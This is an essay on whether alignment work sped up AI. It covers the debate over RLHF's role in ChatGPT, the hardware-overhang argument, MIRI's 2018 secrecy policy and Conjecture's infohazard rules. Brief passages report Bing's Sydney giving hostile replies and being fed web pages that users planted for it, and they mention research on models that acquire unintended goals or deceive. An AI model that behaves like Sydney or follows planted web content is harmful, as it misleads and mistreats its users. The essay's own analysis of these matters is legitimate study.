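Christiano published his defence two months after ChatGPT came out. His first argument was that it is hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions. Someone who says "RLHF wouldn't fix this" will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem, and will learn less than someone who can study a real system. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to judge, added a scientific reason in a 2026 comment on Ngo's essay. If researchers had skipped RLHF and succeeded with *debate*, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or whether the human labels alone would have done as well.

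The timing is harder to defend, as Christiano conceded in the comments. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working at about the size of "curie", one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work didn't go well even on GPT-3. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models.

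He also argued that somebody was going to develop RLHF. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF made little difference to profits at the time, and companies would have had a strong reason to invent it once it did. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he thought people should expect their accidental contribution to be small unless the details of a case showed otherwise.

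A commenter objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner. This is a fair reply, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If his team brought RLHF forward by two years, it also brought forward the alignment research and the products that depend on RLHF.

Christiano thought RLHF added little to the capabilities that make AI dangerous, and sped up progress only indirectly, by making AI more useful. He also thought it generally unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would oppose new ones. That might suit someone who only wanted lower taxes, but it would probably make the taxes people do pay more costly to society.

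Long after the post appeared, he added a footnote with what he called a wild guess about his own influence. The guess covers RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He put himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, though not the top ten, and guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over the period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He accepted that this was a big acceleration for one person. But he didn't think that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did major harm, because people were doing so little work per week to reduce AI risk in 2018.

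### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused to see someone claim, so soon after ChatGPT, that RLHF hardly mattered commercially. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He thought that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, and credited at least half of that effect to RLHF.

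Habryka also did not think RLHF had been inevitable. In the year and a half that by his count separated GPT-3 from ChatGPT, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The gap was actually longer, since Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF dates GPT-3 to 2020 and ChatGPT to 2022. DeepMind had Sparrow, but Irving, who worked on it, had come from OpenAI's RLHF team, so it was hardly an independent discovery. Christiano answered that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. The history can't settle whether others would have developed RLHF anyway,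 because they had less reason to do so while alignment researchers were already developing it.

The two then compared the $10 billion with total investment in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed that this total, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. To check whether $10 billion was plausible, he supposed that investment varies by about 50 per cent from year to year and that about half of the variation depends on which products succeed. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of that. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high and guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion between them. If the total were smaller, $10 billion would be a much larger share of it,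 but the estimate would also be less plausible.

Christiano had at first called the estimate unreasonable. Many other things had affected AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, the unexpected effectiveness of transformers and decisions by Google's leaders, and he thought that effects as large as Habryka's estimate would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. His original objection also had a statistical flaw, which came up in the thread. He should have added the variances of independent effects instead of their sizes. A hundred independent causes that each push investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion.

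If progress were proportional to investment, investing 2 to 5 per cent more for one year would produce 1 to 2.6 weeks of extra progress. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would speed up progress by less than a week, and that a 2 to 5 per cent increase in total investment would speed it up by 1 to 2 weeks, depending on factors such as diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people. After allowing for other factors, he estimated that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

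Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's 1 to 2. Much of the difference comes from Habryka's expectation that the new money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does, and so would shorten timelines 3 to 5 times as much per dollar. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached his higher figure by also allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and by expecting the first investments to attract others. He had no data for the multiplier. He had previously guessed that money spent on general AI research speeds things up ten times as much as money spent on applications, and he said he was hugely uncertain about it.

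These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka and Christiano disagreed much more about RLHF. If RLHF accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figure implies that RLHF shortened the time to powerful AI by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues, which implies that RLHF contributed close to nothing. The argument about RLHF therefore depends less on the multiplier than on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without RLHF.

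Habryka worried at least as much about ChatGPT bringing more companies into the race as about any weeks by which it hastened powerful AI. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and he expected regulation to be harder once both had committed themselves. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs can make the public more willing to support regulation.

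### The models they compared

Two OpenAI models looked like a natural experiment, since OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised training on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. People in the thread who had used the models disagreed. One, who worked with them most days, had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had run several small Turing tests on 002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better on the day it came out.

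This comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because 002 had also learned from human ratings. Some researchers count its training as a form of reinforcement learning. The comparison is between two ways of using people's judgements, but a world without RLHF research might have had neither. OpenAI may also have changed the training data or other methods between the two models. Both models came from a stronger base model than GPT-3, so Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

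Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's design. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with the public and made it easy to use. People hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and found out all at once. Several commenters agreed that a free and convenient chat window explained most of the excitement. This is plausible, but the lack of similar excitement about 003 is poor evidence for it, because 003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT.

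Tests of ordinary ability could also miss what matters to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. One commenter pointed out that a small gain in accuracy doesn't show how a model will behave when huge numbers of strangers try to make it say something scandalous. Habryka thought this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. If RLHF mainly prevents terrible answers, it could make a company willing to release a product while barely changing the model's average score.

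Microsoft seemed to provide a test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot, known as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Sydney became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Gwern, the pseudonymous writer on deep learning, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence for his side because, if Gwern was right, Sydney showed what the next best method produced, and Habryka considered the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

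Another participant in the thread accepted Gwern's further suggestion that Microsoft had trained the model badly. Sydney often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA model, which was also trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation but remained somewhat sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with supervised training alone, its failures would remain substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

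Ngo still relied on Sydney in 2026, and stated as fact that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He also cited the InstructGPT result against Christiano's claim that supervised training would have done about as well. He added that the 175-billion-parameter model in that comparison had received supervised training, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI calls it only a GPT-3 model. InstructGPT's training included human-written demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning, so if the larger model had neither, the comparison shows their combined effect, not what reinforcement learning adds. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the small model had probably overfitted to the labellers' tastes. Ngo first thought this changed little, then agreed that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

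A proper test would take one base model, spend the same amount on supervised training and on RLHF, and release both versions through the same interface to similar groups of users. Without such a test, the evidence supports Christiano on ordinary answers, which reinforcement learning seems to improve only modestly. Habryka's stronger point remains open because nobody in the exchange had measured how much RLHF reduced the embarrassing failures that could keep a product off the market.

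### The overhang argument

Another reason Christiano did not worry much about faster progress was that it could reduce the *overhang*, the stock of unused potential that people could exploit quickly once they noticed it. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate language models for longer, so progress would be slower at first but then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Low spending on training could also leave an overhang. Developers willing to spend up to $100 billion could scale up tenfold if the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion, but a hundredfold if they cost $1 billion. Christiano thought the $10 billion scenario significantly better.

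His conclusion depends on when safety research is most productive. He expected most of the effective work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, which might show realistic forms of deception. Suppose a piece of research brings powerful AI forward by *D* weeks, but using up the overhang early slows later progress enough to return a fraction *f* of those weeks near the dangerous stage. If a week at that stage is worth *w* times as much as a week now, the net change, measured in present weeks, is

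−*D* + *wfD* = *D*(*wf* − 1)

The acceleration helps only if *wf* is greater than 1. Christiano wrote that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of delay, which puts *wf* between a half and 1. So even on his account, RLHF lost safety work a little time, and his case for it depends on its other benefits making up for that loss.

Ngo disputed the overhang argument in 2026, writing that progress usually builds on earlier progress, so doing something sooner normally lets people do more later. The argument therefore works only if something else, such as a shortage of hardware, holds them back. But safety advocates had used it to justify faster work on algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would be the limit. By 2026 hardware looked like a weak limit too, since AI had attracted enormous investment. Ngo cited an estimate that it accounted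 for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He added that many safety researchers now took seriously the possibility that AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without new hardware, in which case using up the hardware overhang early would not have protected anyone.

Commenters defended a narrower version of the argument. They said it had always been that progress past any given level of capability would be slower, not that powerful AI would arrive later. Progress would be slower because the world would reach that level with fewer chips. This would hold even if AI systems improved their own software, since they would have less hardware to run on. The defender who made this case admitted that it might fail if impressive products cause people to build more hardware. Another wrote that the hardware race would have been steeper if it had started later,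 with proportionally less time for alignment research during it.

The admission about hardware is damaging in the case of RLHF because Habryka's complaint was that ChatGPT had attracted investment. If he is right about the $10 billion, it is less likely that an early ChatGPT left the world with fewer chips when AI becomes dangerous. Marks, who found most of Christiano's reasoning sound, thought the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another reader, who had once found them extremely convincing, now doubted that four more years of ordinary hardware improvement would have made a delayed boom much faster.

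### Reinforcement learning since ChatGPT

Developers have since found other ways to get what RLHF provides. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some of the human comparisons with judgements by an AI system. *Direct preference optimisation*, a technique from 2023, keeps the human comparisons but removes the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best possible solution to the RLHF objective satisfies

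*r*(answer) = β log(*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(answer) / *p*ₒₗd(answer)) + a constant for each prompt

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the constant, so a developer can put the right-hand side into the formula for people's preferences and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This supports Christiano's view that companies could have managed without the reinforcement learning step. But it is weak evidence of what they would have done without RLHF research, because the derivation starts from the RLHF objective.

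Reinforcement learning itself became more important for a different purpose, which was training "reasoning models" that write out long chains of working before they answer. Lambert's timeline dates these models, and OpenAI's o1, to 2024. Developers train them largely on tasks that a computer can check. A correct answer to a mathematics problem might earn a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, with no human judge or learned reward model. This made models much better at mathematics and programming, which looks more like a gain in dangerous capabilities than making a chatbot more polite does.

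If this kind of training developed from RLHF, the 2023 estimates were too low, because they counted only ChatGPT's effect on investment. There is some continuity between the two methods. Both have a language model produce answers and then make the rewarded ones more likely. Christiano also recalls that his colleagues had to build significant infrastructure for the first RLHF project on language models. Teams that had spent years getting reinforcement learning to run on large models were presumably better prepared to try it on mathematics.

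RLHF's specific contribution, though, was a way to learn a reward from human judgements, and tasks with checkable answers don't need a learned reward. Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards is also much older than RLHF, since programs had long learned to play games using the score as the reward. Schulman had developed PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF, as part of general research on reinforcement learning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1-Zero model that a developer can apply reinforcement learning with automatic checks to a pretrained model without an RLHF stage first. RLHF was therefore not a technical prerequisite for reasoning models, but the practice it gave engineers may still have made those models arrive sooner. Nobody seems to have estimated how much sooner.

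Human judgement is still useful for tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as evaluating an argument or a research plan. Alignment researchers developed methods for supervising these tasks as a successor to RLHF, and Ngo expects those methods to remove the next big obstacle to capabilities. He thinks they will produce valuable training data for current models but won't be reliable enough to oversee much more capable ones. If he is right, there will soon be the same dispute about these methods as there was about RLHF.

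### Judgements in 2026

Christiano, Irving and others had justified RLHF as a step towards better ways of supervising AI, but Ngo thought the next step, "to a first approximation", never came. He saw little difference between the engineering and what a far-sighted person would have done to maximise capabilities. He also complained that the original version of Christiano's defence didn't mention ChatGPT, and he read it more as a defence of past choices than as a neutral evaluation.

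But Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks knowing this would take large-scale reasoning that he can't do reliably. He accuses people of using calculations too flexible to constrain them, and of reaching the conclusions that suited their careers. A commenter pointed out that this fits Christiano badly, because he left OpenAI to work at a small alignment theory organisation. Someone also recalled that Yudkowsky, who seldom admires such research, had praised the follow-up paper to OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, because the researchers had expected the method to break down under too much optimisation and had measured how far they could push it. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF might have been a reasonable bet at the time.

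Marks agreed with Ngo that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and so accelerated it, but he thought this was almost unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also wanted a more careful account of the benefits. He said that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in readable language, and that they give some help on tasks without checkable answers. He thought both safety work and luck had contributed to this. Marks has an interest in the answer because he works at Anthropic, and Ngo has one because he has staked a good deal on the opposite view.

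Another commenter challenged the value of getting such benefits early, arguing that companies will fix any fault that is obvious and bad for business. Safety researchers who fix it sooner may only make the next model arrive earlier, leaving the world no more time to study the improved systems. On this view, researchers should use the time before companies fix the fault to work on problems that companies overlook. RLHF is a good example of work this commenter would leave to companies, since Christiano says they would have developed it once it mattered commercially. Someone replied to the commenter that a fault can be obvious enough for one company to fix without being obvious enough to make every company wait until the problem is solved.

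## MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep results private by default

OpenAI's researchers published their work on RLHF, and people argued about the consequences afterwards. MIRI instead decided to keep most of its results private. Yudkowsky and two others had founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He came to think this was dangerous, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. By 2018 it was doing mathematical research on how an AI should reason about a world that contains the AI itself, and had recently begun a programme of software experiments.

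MIRI was most secretive about its new programme. Neural networks are usually trained by *gradient descent*, which adjusts them step by step to reduce their errors. This produces capable systems that nobody understands well. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand and align from the start. It called its broader aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old who tries to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused about infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700.

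MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, published in November 2018, that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Most research institutes publish results unless they have a reason to withhold them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote much of the announcement and said he was explaining what he believed, not trying to give an argument that would convince any rational person. Only some of his reasons for the policy concerned AI capabilities.

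### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares thought it was very hard to predict which ideas a new insight would lead to, and he used two analogies to explain what this meant for publishing.

One was *interval arithmetic*. A computer normally gives the square root of 2 as a single number, such as 1.4142, which is slightly wrong because of rounding. In interval arithmetic, it takes lower and upper bounds for the input and returns lower and upper bounds for the answer, such as 1.4142 and 1.4143, so the user knows how large the error could be. Developing this method took careful thought about rounding and was a real advance, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Discovering it therefore carried no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. If MIRI's results turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, so that the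 people building powerful AI would use them.

The other was probability theory. Nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. For example, if a classifier gives the correct label a probability of *p*, training usually penalises it by −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, so the classifier learns to avoid confident mistakes. A theory of how to align AI might also start out abstract but later suggest new ways to make AI more capable. If so, Soares thought it much less clear that MIRI should share it widely.

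MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own work would resemble, and thought it might take five or ten years to see where an insight led. It concluded that it should be conservative about releasing information and might have to delay publication for a very long time.

The probability analogy is less worrying if powerful AI is near. Centuries passed between the first work on probability and the first neural networks, so an abstract insight would have to be applied far more quickly to affect AI that arrives within a decade or two. Soares conceded that if deep learning was already close to producing general AI, MIRI's theories were unlikely to influence capabilities in time, and most of their effect would come from helping people align deep learning systems directly. But people at MIRI disagreed about how soon general AI would arrive, and he didn't want to commit to a policy that was safe only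 if it arrived soon.

Withholding results, by contrast, does the most harm when powerful AI is close, because other alignment researchers have few years to use whatever MIRI releases late. If powerful AI is decades away, MIRI can wait to see where an insight leads and still publish it in time. MIRI's rule therefore made more sense for people who expected powerful AI to take a long time.

### Freedom to think

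MIRI also expected secrecy to make its researchers more productive. They knew that an idea about alignment might eventually help capabilities, and working out whether it would took a lot of effort, so many of them avoided ideas they hadn't checked, even ones that were probably safe to share. Soares feared that this ruled out a wide range of thoughts, perhaps including most of the deep insights they were looking for.

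MIRI had tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew the ideas would stay private, except perhaps after a long and irritating approval process. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. The new rule extended this privacy to everyday work, so researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and consider whether it was dangerous only when somebody wanted to release it. Soares said this helped even when the fear that an idea was dangerous turned out to be paranoid or silly.

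The argument that secrecy makes research faster is unusual, because people who favour secrecy usually accept slower research for the sake of safety. The evidence for it was thin. Researchers were describing their own thinking, and MIRI reported no comparison of what they produced in closed and open settings. A retreat also gives people fewer distractions, which could explain part of the improvement. And the inhibition came from worrying about capabilities, so secrecy would not free a researcher who had never had that worry.

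Some people outside MIRI recognised the problem, though. In a LessWrong comment under Bensinger's (2018) link to the announcement, *On MIRI's new research directions*, David Manheim wrote that people in biosecurity also avoid talking publicly about how to prevent the things they fear, because it could give bad actors ideas. He added that keeping what they think about separate from what they discuss has a real downside.

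The benefit depends on researchers being able to talk freely to each other. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that they couldn't. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation.) She wrote that many colleagues had secret projects she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could connect people working on similar projects. She also recalled pressure not to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that serious discussion of the subject would make it arrive sooner.

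If this is right, MIRI had freed each researcher to think more openly but put up new barriers between researchers. But Taylor left before MIRI announced the rule, so her account doesn't show how MIRI applied it later. Others have also challenged her reliability. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a LessWrong discussion of a second post by Taylor, Soares replied to the passages that cited him and wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Other commenters thought she often misinterpreted what people had said.

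Taylor associated the secrecy with a growing belief among MIRI's leaders that powerful AI would arrive soon. By Soares's reasoning, that belief should have made them less worried about speeding up AI capabilities. But it would still have given them a reason to want faster research, so they might have adopted the rule mainly to work faster.

### Reasons that have little to do with capabilities

Explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders takes time that researchers could spend developing them. Soares also thought that people use a surprising amount of mental effort wondering how their work will look to others. He noted that solitary or isolated scientists have often done the early work in a field, and that many start-up founders find it useful to work in secret at first. He didn't consider this a major reason for privacy on its own.

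Ben Pace, a LessWrong reader, found it more persuasive. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone in the 1940s gave him confidence in his ability. But such examples are a biased sample, because people seldom quote mathematicians who spent years alone pursuing a mistaken idea.

MIRI also thought that outsiders would gain little from its early results. Soares thought its current work was, at best, like the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed that understanding in three lines of mathematics, and most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Readers often missed the point of even MIRI's finished papers, and Soares kept meeting people who had read some of them and badly misunderstood why MIRI had done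 the research.

His main example was *logical induction*, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it contained no practical engineering. In 2018 Soares observed that machine learning researchers weren't using the theory and said that they weren't supposed to.

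If outsiders can't do anything with a result, publishing it does little harm, so the fear of helping capabilities is a weak reason to keep it private. MIRI could answer that a result might be useless now and dangerous after ten years of development. But it might also become useful to other alignment researchers over the same ten years, and they could start on it sooner if MIRI published it.

A shortage of time also doesn't fully justify MIRI's rule. It is a good reason not to make researchers write papers, but not to stop them from sharing existing notes. Donald Hobson, another reader, suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps online once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe.

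### Expected costs and early criticism

MIRI expected the rule to have substantial costs:

- It would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge their ability, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would not get its insights as it produced them.
- Visitors and outside scholars would give it less feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth funding.
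- Keeping research private would bring administrative work and social friction.

MIRI planned to work hard to offset the damage to hiring, and wasn't very worried about failing to speed up other people's research. It expected to suffer the remaining drawbacks more or less in full. Soares said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the rule years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

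The early criticism was mild. Pace called the rule a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field, but thought it made sense for an organisation that only wanted to make research progress. Hobson was concerned about future researchers. He argued that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably still students, and that they learned to think about alignment by reading what MIRI published. A reader planning a dissertation on limiting what AI systems try to do said it would be frustrating to duplicate work MIRI had already done, but accepted that the policy might still be beneficial.

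John Maxwell, also commenting on LessWrong, argued for independent teams. He cited a description of NASA having three teams write the same software separately and then letting the programs vote, because they are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. Several approaches to alignment could similarly protect against each other's flaws. This doesn't require teams to publish as they go, and teams that share everything may copy each other's mistakes, but somebody must eventually be able to compare the approaches.

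Maxwell also gave MIRI some feedback of the kind it expected to lose. He pointed out that it used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought these had little in common and that conflating them was confusing MIRI unnecessarily. Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to gradient descent could look like, and doubted that any choice of design would make an image classifier simple. Both were responding to a few general paragraphs, and might have given more useful feedback on the technical work.

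*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* later argued that a central organisation could let the best researchers share dangerous ideas with each other while hiding them from everyone else, but that MIRI had not lived up to this potential. If Taylor's memory is accurate, colleagues couldn't ask about each other's projects, which would be an extreme example of the problem.

### How hiring and funding went

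MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. In its review of 2018, it reported three hires and said the total would most likely be six to eight. One of the three was James Payor, who later criticized publishing interpretability research. MIRI made up for its low visibility by looking for candidates in person. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each. These figures don't show how much the privacy rule affected hiring, because MIRI announced the rule only near the end of the year and was looking for an unusual kind of person anyway.

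Secrecy doesn't seem to have hurt MIRI's funding much, at least at first. In 2020 it received about $4.4 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $0.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.1 million from others. MIRI (2020) called its funding situation good and didn't hold a fundraiser that winter. But more than two-thirds of that money came from Open Philanthropy. A large funder can ask questions in private, while small donors mostly have to rely on what an organisation publishes. The figures are therefore weak evidence that another organisation could keep its research secret and still raise money.

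### The research after 2018

MIRI described its 2018 progress on the new research as steady and significant, though much slower than it wanted. It had also kept more of its work private than its staff expected. Scott Garrabrant, who led its more theoretical research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas. When he later graded the published results, they fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. In the study of how an agent can model a world larger than itself, for instance, he had predicted "modest" progress and found it "limited". MIRI warned that these grades did not represent its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it was too hard to guess what it would disclose, so outsiders lost one way of checking its judgement.

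Some results stayed unpublished only because nobody had written them up. In 2018 Soares mentioned he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is roughly the problem of how an AI can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". The following year MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming.

By December 2019, MIRI was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought powerful AI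 might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI confirmed in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the research back.

The 2020 update described the failed project only in general terms. MIRI released a fair amount of other research in these years, including *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to its theoretical work, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on AI systems that acquire goals different from the ones their developers trained them to pursue. In 2020 it called two mathematical frameworks its most interesting public work, one for describing agents and the other for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. But MIRI cautioned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

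MIRI did not find a replacement for the failed project. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had seen the public and policymakers take warnings about AI more seriously than expected. It hired for a technical governance team and prepared a book for general readers. MIRI (2025) describes its goal as stopping the race to build superintelligence through international coordination. In 2018 MIRI had justified its secrecy partly by saying it was not doing outreach, but outreach had since become its main activity, and it had much less alignment research to keep secret.

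### What outsiders can infer

Ambitious research often fails, and MIRI's might have failed even if it had been done openly, so its failure doesn't show that the secrecy was a mistake. Outsiders also can't tell whether the rule prevented any harm, because they wouldn't know if MIRI had found and withheld an idea that would have brought powerful AI forward by a year.

MIRI predicted that the rule would speed up its research significantly, even after allowing for the drawbacks. Two years later, it gave slow progress as a reason for ending the project. Secrecy may still have sped up the research, but not by enough to save the project. Taylor doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but she had left before most of the private research was done, and she admitted that her disillusionment might have made her exaggerate the change.

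Comparing MIRI's private research with the research it published at the same time wouldn't show the effect of secrecy either, even to someone who could read both. MIRI's leaders were most excited about the private programme and gave it most of their attention. It was also a different kind of research, based on building software. Any difference in results could be due to the subject or the people involved rather than the secrecy.

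The secrecy probably made the failure less informative. Soares wasn't sure whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had carried it out badly, and if others had been able to read the technical details, they might have helped him find out. Someone now looking for an alternative to gradient descent knows that a well-funded group tried for about three years and gave up. The same idea may still be worth pursuing if MIRI carried it out badly, but not if the theory was wrong.

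## Conjecture's written policy for secret and private projects

MIRI's 2018 announcement mostly explained why it wanted privacy. In 2022, Conjecture published detailed instructions for keeping secrets, including who must approve which decisions and which word processor to use with care.

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, and Leahy ran it. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Conjecture* (2022), the company was a for-profit organisation with venture capital funding, and most of its early staff came from EleutherAI. Leahy and Black had started EleutherAI with Leo Gao in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3. Its volunteers worked largely in public, and their GPT-J, released in June 2021, was then the largest open GPT-3-style model.

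Leahy explained the change of approach in reply to a reader's question, before the policy was finished. He said EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything, and would not have released a model that was unprecedentedly large or better than the state of the art. He thought its members had done well at not promoting every discovery, but that there were obvious limits to how well such an open community could contain information. He wanted privacy to be the default at Conjecture so that people would have time to consider whether to share an idea before they did, and he expected that much of the work would still be made public.

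He also thought it almost guaranteed that serious work on aligning current kinds of AI would turn up ways to make them more capable. He reasoned, much as Habryka did about RLHF, that a small advance in alignment can remove an obstacle to a model's usefulness. Conjecture would therefore not release its models by default either, although it might release some after consulting outside researchers. EleutherAI continued as before.

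Others had asked for written guidance earlier. Vanessa Kosoy's *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (September 2020) started from the premise that AI is a danger "and therefore research into AI might be dangerous" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *Infohazards*, 2020). A participant in a LessWrong discussion warned that pushing similar guidelines on researchers from outside would only make them defensive. Conjecture avoided that problem by writing rules for itself. Kosoy, Yudkowsky, Christiano and others gave feedback on the draft, and Conjecture said that reviewers disagreed about parts of it.

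### The rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* sorts every project into one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | All project members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture or another alignment organisation | All project members agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
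| Public | Anyone | – |

Each secret or private project has an *access document*, which lists who knows about it and any details they may share more widely. Staff must treat everything else connected with a secret project as secret. Conjecture preferred to make whole projects secret rather than single ideas, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary.

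An "infohazard coordinator" has access to every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. Leahy held the role, with Alfour, Black and Adam Shimi next in line, in that order. Conjecture also wanted its leader to know everything the company was working on. Other staff learn only what they need to know. They may say that they work on secret projects but nothing more, and ideally nobody else knows how many such projects there are.

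Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to accept unless he can justify refusing. In general, any new project that could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress starts as a secret. Conjecture gave five examples of information to presume hazardous:

1. Code that trains networks faster.
2. A new technique that trains networks faster.
3. A new and specific theory that leads to such techniques.
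4. The fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for training networks faster.
5. The fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

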